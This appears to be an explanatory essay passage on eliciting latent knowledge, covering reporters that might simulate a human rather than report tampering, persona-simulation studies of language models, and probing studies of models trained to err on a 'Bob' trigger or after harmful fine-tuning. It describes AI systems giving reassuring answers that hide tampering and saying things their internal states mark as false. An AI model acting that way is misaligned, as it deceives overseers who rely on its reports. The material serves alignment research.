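Christiano and colleagues would train many reporters with different data and penalties if they suddenly had to use a powerful AI. They would reject a plan if any reporter warned of tampering. They reason that a bad reporter usually fails by giving the reassuring answer a human would give, so even one warning deserves attention. This works only if at least one reporter detects the tampering, which the evidence from the penalties doesn't guarantee. If the predictor makes it easy to point to a human, all the reporters might end up pointing to the same one.

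In 2021, the idea Christiano and colleagues found most promising was to look at why a reporter's answers are consistent with each other. If the diamond is in the room after ten minutes, for example, it will probably still be there after eleven. A translator's answers about the two times agree because the predictor itself connects the two facts, whereas a simulator's agree because it produces a story that a human would find consistent. They hoped that training could favour the first kind of reason, but they had no precise definition of a reason.

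They also disagreed among themselves about the prospects. Christiano gave about a 50% chance that some solution works however the predictor turns out, and a 25% chance of major progress within a year. The center's later research has followed the idea about reasons more than the penalties, and looks for formal explanations of why a neural network behaves as it does. As of October 2026, the center did not appear to have announced a training method that meets the 2021 standard.

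## What do language models show about pointing to a person inside a learned model?

A language model learns to predict text by and about many people, so it contains some model of how people act. A prompt asking it to answer like Marie Curie uses that model instead of supplying a new one. Such prompts can test how well a short pointer specifies a person, although they correspond only loosely to the two descriptions of a mentor.

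### A prompt as a locator

In this comparison, the trained model corresponds to the computed world, and a prompt about one person corresponds to the locator. Fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on new examples, can come closer to a direct description, because if the examples come from one person, the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) store information about how she answers.

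A trained model is far larger than a short program for the laws of physics, though. Llama 3.1 70B has 70 billion weights, which at 16 bits each take up about 1.1×10^12 bits, seven million times Hutter's higher estimate for the laws. Much of what those weights encode, such as languages, institutions and common opinions, is a result of history. Because the weights already contain this information, a prompt needs no history bits for it, just as a reporter's pointer into a predictor needs none.

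Training also adjusts a model's weights to improve its predictions, rather than choosing programs by their length. Nobody can yet tell from the trained weights whether the model represents a person as a mind, as a member of a group or as a list of habits. Experiments can therefore measure how much personal data a particular model needs for a given accuracy, but not which of two complete programs would have a higher probability under a universal prior.

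A famous person's name in a prompt points the model to material about that person in its training data. The data usually contains little or nothing about a private person, so a description of her can only narrow the predictions to people like her. The model then resembles the program that averages over everyone who fits the mentor's record so far.

### Naming a famous person

Li, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues (*InterviewSim*, 2026) collected interviews with 1,000 public figures, averaging 11.5 hours per person. For the main comparison, they chose 100 people with especially long records and had GPT-4.1 answer 30,355 questions from those people's most recent interviews.

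Given only the person's name, the model correctly answered 85.9% of multiple-choice questions about what the person had said. Adding 1,000 of the person's earlier answers raised this to 89.3%. The earlier answers helped more with free-form responses, where the share that contradicted known facts about the person fell from 19.9% to 12.4%, according to Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of three judge models.

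Picking one person out of eight billion takes 33 bits. At the five characters per word and 1 bit per character used earlier for typing, 1,000 interview answers averaging 84.5 words hold about 420,000 bits. The score was 85.9% with the first 33 bits, and the next 420,000 added only 3.4 percentage points. But every prompt in the comparison includes the name, so these scores don't show how many questions a model could get right without it, by ruling out implausible options.

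### Interviews with a thousand strangers

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, studied 1,052 ordinary American adults. An AI interviewer talked to each of them for about two hours. A language model then read each person's transcript and answered survey questions as that person. The participants answered the same questions themselves twice, two weeks apart. The first version of the work reported a relative accuracy of 85%, which is the simulations' accuracy divided by the participants' own consistency over the two weeks (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025, *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*).

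That ratio can be high even if a simulation uses no information about the individual. In the revised version, which uses Claude Opus 5.5, guessing the sample's most common answer to each question was right 59.3% of the time on 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. The participants matched their own earlier answers 79.5% of the time, so this guessing method has a relative accuracy of 75%. A better measure is how much of the gap between 59.3% and 79.5% a simulation closes.

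| Information about the person | Rough number of bits | Accuracy | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (most common answer) | 0 | 59.3% | 0% |
| Age, sex, race, party and ideology | 15 | 60.4% | 5% |
| About 220 other survey answers | 500 | 69.3% | 50% |
| A random fifth of the interview | 6,500 | 67.1% | 39% |
| The whole interview | 32,000 | 69.4% | 50% |
| Interview and survey answers | 32,500 | 72.8% | 67% |
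| The person's own earlier answers | – | 79.5% | 100% |

The bit counts are estimates that assume 5 bits per word of interview and about 2 bits per survey answer. The interview contains about a millionth as many bits as the tighter upper bound on a direct description of a person, yet it closes half the gap. The survey answers close as much of the gap with about 1/60 as many bits as the interview, so the relevance of the information seems to matter more than the amount.

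The interviews state the answer to about one survey question in ten and give a basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. For example, if a participant says she is enrolled in school but doesn't mention whether she has a supervisor at work, the model can still infer that a full-time student is unlikely to have one. The prompt only has to include the fact about her from the transcript, because the model learned the general rule in training.

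Park and two of the co-authors have since co-founded a company that develops such simulations, though the data collection and first analyses came before that.

### Digital twins that stay close to the average

Peng and colleagues found much weaker agreement between simulations and the individuals they represent. They built the simulations, which they call digital twins, from people's answers to more than 500 questions. They then invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies, on subjects such as hiring algorithms and sharing misinformation. The studies had 1,784 participants in total and measured 164 outcomes.

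Twins built from all the data scored 0.748 on a scale where 1 means that every twin gave exactly its human's answer. Twins built from demographic facts alone scored 0.746, a model with no personal information scored 0.734, and random answers scored 0.629. For each outcome, the researchers also checked whether people who gave higher answers had twins that did so too. The average correlation, where 1 would be perfect, was 0.20 with all the data, 0.15 with demographics alone and 0.08 with no personal information.

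*Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) reanalysed these data and three other datasets. It split each answer into the average answer to that question and the person's deviation from that average. In all four datasets, predicting that each person would give the other participants' average answer beat the language model, by 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100. The model's predictions explained only 1.8% to 10.8% of the variance in the deviations.

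The twins did use some personal information. The model explained 4.4% of the variance in the data from the 19 studies, but less than 0.04% when Ahn and colleagues reassigned the predictions to other participants.

The deviations are not mostly random either. When people in one dataset answered the same questions twice, about four weeks apart, 61.2% of the variance in their deviations was stable. Most of the stable part was specific to particular questions, as when someone likes jazz but dislikes cilantro more than most people do. The language model recovered about a tenth of that part, while people's own earlier answers recovered 58%.

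These percentages can be turned into bits. If the deviations follow a normal distribution, a prediction that explains a share R² of their variance supplies

½ log2(1 / (1 − R²)) bits per answer.

The stable 61.2% of the variance corresponds to 0.68 bits per answer. In the same dataset, the model explained 5.28% of the variance, or 0.04 bits per answer. If each of the 500 answers in a persona is a choice among five options, the answers contain about 1,200 bits. At 0.04 bits saved per answer, a program that includes them would have to predict about 30,000 further answers before its better predictions made up for its extra length.

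A better method might make up the difference sooner. Ridge regression, a simple statistical technique, explained 15.35% of the variance from the same personal records. It had the advantage of learning from other participants' answers to the questions it was predicting, which the language model was not given. Even so, its result shows that the records contain more information about each person than the language model's predictions reflect.

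The choice of questions may explain a good part of why the simulations of Park and colleagues did so much better. On questions about support for policies, the model in the repeated-answer dataset recovered 13.4 of the 55.7 percentage points of variance that were stable and specific to the person and question. On other questions, it recovered only 0.4 of 49.7. The General Social Survey's questions are mostly about attitudes and circumstances, which people also describe in interviews and other surveys.

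Park and colleagues' own results support this. Their participants also played five economic games for real money, and no prompted simulation predicted their choices more closely than the sample's average did. For an agent that relies on a mentor, this is the more worrying result, because the agent needs to predict what she would do rather than what she would say in a survey.

Basic facts about a person may help even less in experiments. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) put details such as the participant's age before the transcript of a psychological experiment. Across the models tested, the effect on predicting that participant ranged from slightly harmful (−0.02 standard deviations) to slightly helpful (0.02).

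### Prompting or fine-tuning on the same people

Prompting and fine-tuning can use the same personal data. Fine-tuning may change millions of weights, but repeating the same training on the same data reproduces those changes. Given the original model, the changes therefore take no more bits to describe than the data plus a fixed training program. The two methods may differ in how well the model uses the data.

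Li and colleagues compared the two methods on Qwen3-8B, a small open model. They trained a separate set of extra weights for each of the 100 public figures, using about 1,375 of the person's interview answers (roughly 580,000 bits). The prompted version received 100 answers (about 42,000 bits).

| Measure | Name only | 100 answers in the prompt | Fine-tuned on about 1,375 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
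| Similarity to the real answers (1 to 5) | 2.67 | 2.73 | 2.44 |
| Answers that contradict known facts | 14.7% | 13.8% | 16.6% |
| Match with the person's personality traits | 74.8% | 74.8% | 77.8% |
| Correct multiple-choice answers | 74.4% | 75.4% | 79.0% |

They conclude that fine-tuning captures how a person communicates but not what the person knows. The last row doesn't fit this conclusion well, since the multiple-choice questions test facts from the interviews. Perhaps the fine-tuned model stored more facts but used them less reliably when it wrote its own answers.

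Ahn and colleagues examined two models that other researchers had fine-tuned on answers from many participants at once. In the data from the 19 studies, fine-tuning made the predictions almost as varied as real people's answers, increasing their spread from 63% to 93% of the human spread. But the predictions matched individuals less well. The variance they explained through question-specific differences between people fell from 4.31 percentage points to 1.71, and in the second dataset it fell from 5.67 points to 0.52. One set of weights shared by thousands of people is far from describing any of them directly, so training separately for each person might still work better.

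Fine-tuning on individual speakers can make the locator less necessary. *Point of Order* (2025) describes simulations of people speaking at civic meetings. Without the speaker's profile in the prompt, models that had not been fine-tuned often produced generic summaries. Fine-tuned models depended less on the prompt because they already encoded how each speaker behaved. Adding details to the prompt sometimes made these models slightly less consistent.

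A developer can also train a model on other people and then point to one person in it. Park and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on other participants' interviews, surveys and answers to the target questions. With the same information about each new participant in the prompt, the model's accuracy rose from 69.0% to 75.2%. With only demographic facts in training and in the prompt, it reached 62.2%. Better general knowledge of survey respondents therefore helped most when the prompt also had detailed information about the individual.

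Binz, Akata and colleagues took this approach further in *Centaur* (2024), published in *Nature* in 2025. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on Psych-101, a collection of psychological experiments, to predict participants' choices, and presented the result, Centaur, as a general model of human cognition. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) grants that Centaur predicts some participants' choices well, but argues that judging this success requires a careful look at the training data.

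Peng and colleagues tried Centaur as the basis for their digital twins and got worse results than with GPT. They suggest that Centaur's older base model or how they formatted the data may explain this. Another possible explanation is that learning how people choose in experiments doesn't teach a model how to use a long personal record.

### Unusual people and unfamiliar situations

A short pointer depends on what the trained model already contains, so it should work less well for people who are barely covered in the training data. When Li and colleagues extended three of their methods from the 100 people with long records to all 1,000, contradictions rose by about 27% to 40%, including for the method that gives the model only a name. Peng and colleagues found that twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views.

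More personal data can reduce such differences. The accuracy of Park and colleagues' simulations differed by 6.9 percentage points between the best- and worst-predicted education groups when the simulations used only demographic facts, and by 2.7 points when they used interviews and surveys. The participants' own consistency over two weeks differed by 3.5 points between groups, so some people are harder to predict than others, even from their own earlier answers.

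Simulations of people may also be less accurate in unfamiliar situations. In a well-known type of experiment, people tend to keep whichever option is preselected. Peng and colleagues built digital twins that showed this tendency strongly in a classic version of the experiment but not in a new one. They think the classic result was probably in the training data. Testing a simulation on familiar cases could therefore make it look more reliable than it would be in a case nobody has written about.

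The twins also tended to answer factual questions perfectly where people made mistakes. A mentor's policy includes her mistakes and gaps in knowledge, so a prompt that points to her has to keep the model from using knowledge she lacks, as well as add facts about her. An agent might prefer a better-informed mentor, but it would then not be following the person it was supposed to consult.

A prompt that works in one setting may also fail in another. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied prompts that ask a model to answer as a particular kind of person, using 57 attributes and seven pairs of small open models. The effects were sometimes predictable for new questions. But after the researchers reworded the prompts, re-estimating the effects worked better than rescaling the old estimates in all six pairs they tested. A reporter that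 points to a human inside a predictor may be equally sensitive to rewording.

### What the model represents as true

A model that can answer as a particular person can also repeat that person's errors, as a human simulator would. Researchers can study a simple version of this problem by having a model answer as a character who is wrong about known facts, then checking whether the model's internal states still separate true statements from false ones.

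In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) used 12 datasets to fine-tune models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt, and to answer correctly otherwise. They then trained linear probes, which are simple formulas that calculate a score for how true a statement is from a model's internal activations.

Success was measured by AUROC, the chance that a probe gives a randomly chosen true statement a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. The best method trained the probe on pairs of contrasting answers to the same question. It recovered 89% of the gap in AUROC between truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75% on questions harder than those in its training data. So even when the models gave Bob's wrong answers, their internal states usually contained the right ones.

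Bob is an artificial character whose errors the researchers trained into the model. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) used ten historical figures and five typical characters from past eras. For Darwin, for example, they collected false statements he would probably have accepted, such as that an invisible "aether" carries light waves, and false statements on similar topics that he would have rejected.

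They then compared several ways of making Llama 3.3 70B play each character. With a system prompt, the model gave the character's identity every time. After fine-tuning on 300 answers in character, it did so almost every time. A more thorough method, which they call character training, first trains the model to prefer answers that fit the character's worldview, then trains it on the character's descriptions of itself.

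For comparison, they trained models on narrow harmful data, such as bad medical advice. This can make a model behave badly in many other situations, which researchers call emergent misalignment. The next table shows how far each kind of training moved false statements on a scale where 0 is the probe's average for false statements and 1 is its average for true ones. It also shows how often the model stood by such a claim when challenged, and how often it reasoned from the claim when answering another question. The first two rows use historical beliefs. The last row uses misaligned claims, and its shift covers only claims that deny atrocities or praise those responsible.

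| Training | Shift towards "true" | Stood by the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 answers in character | 0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Character training | 0.12 or 0.20, depending on the layer | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Narrow harmful data | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Ordinary role-play changed what the model wrote much more than what it represented as true. Sturgeon and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on a character may only point the model to a character it already contains. If so, fine-tuning can also locate a character, and storing personal data in the weights isn't always a direct description of the person.

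They also trained a probe to tell which false statements a character would accept. Its direction in the model's activations was almost exactly perpendicular to the truth probe's (cosine −0.003). This suggests that the model represents what a character would accept separately from what is true, which is encouraging for anyone who wants a direct translator.

However, the truth probe may respond to how plausible or likely a statement is rather than whether it is true, as Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge. Its scores were still somewhat related to the model's behaviour. The model stood by about 7% of claims scoring one standard deviation below the average and about 27% of those scoring one above.

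Other researchers train models to report on internal states instead of using simple probes. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes methods that train a second model to interpret the first one's activations. Its own method trains an alternative personality inside the original model, which gives that personality direct access to the model's internal states. Developers are in effect pointing to a character that reports information in the model, and they still have to check its answers.

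These tests all separate the truth from one mistaken character's opinion, but not from what well-informed people believe today. Sturgeon and colleagues trained their probe on 800 true and 800 false statements, and a probe for current expert opinion would presumably give almost the same answers on all of them. To tell truth from expert opinion, researchers would need cases where the model is right and the experts are wrong, and some other way to know the answers.
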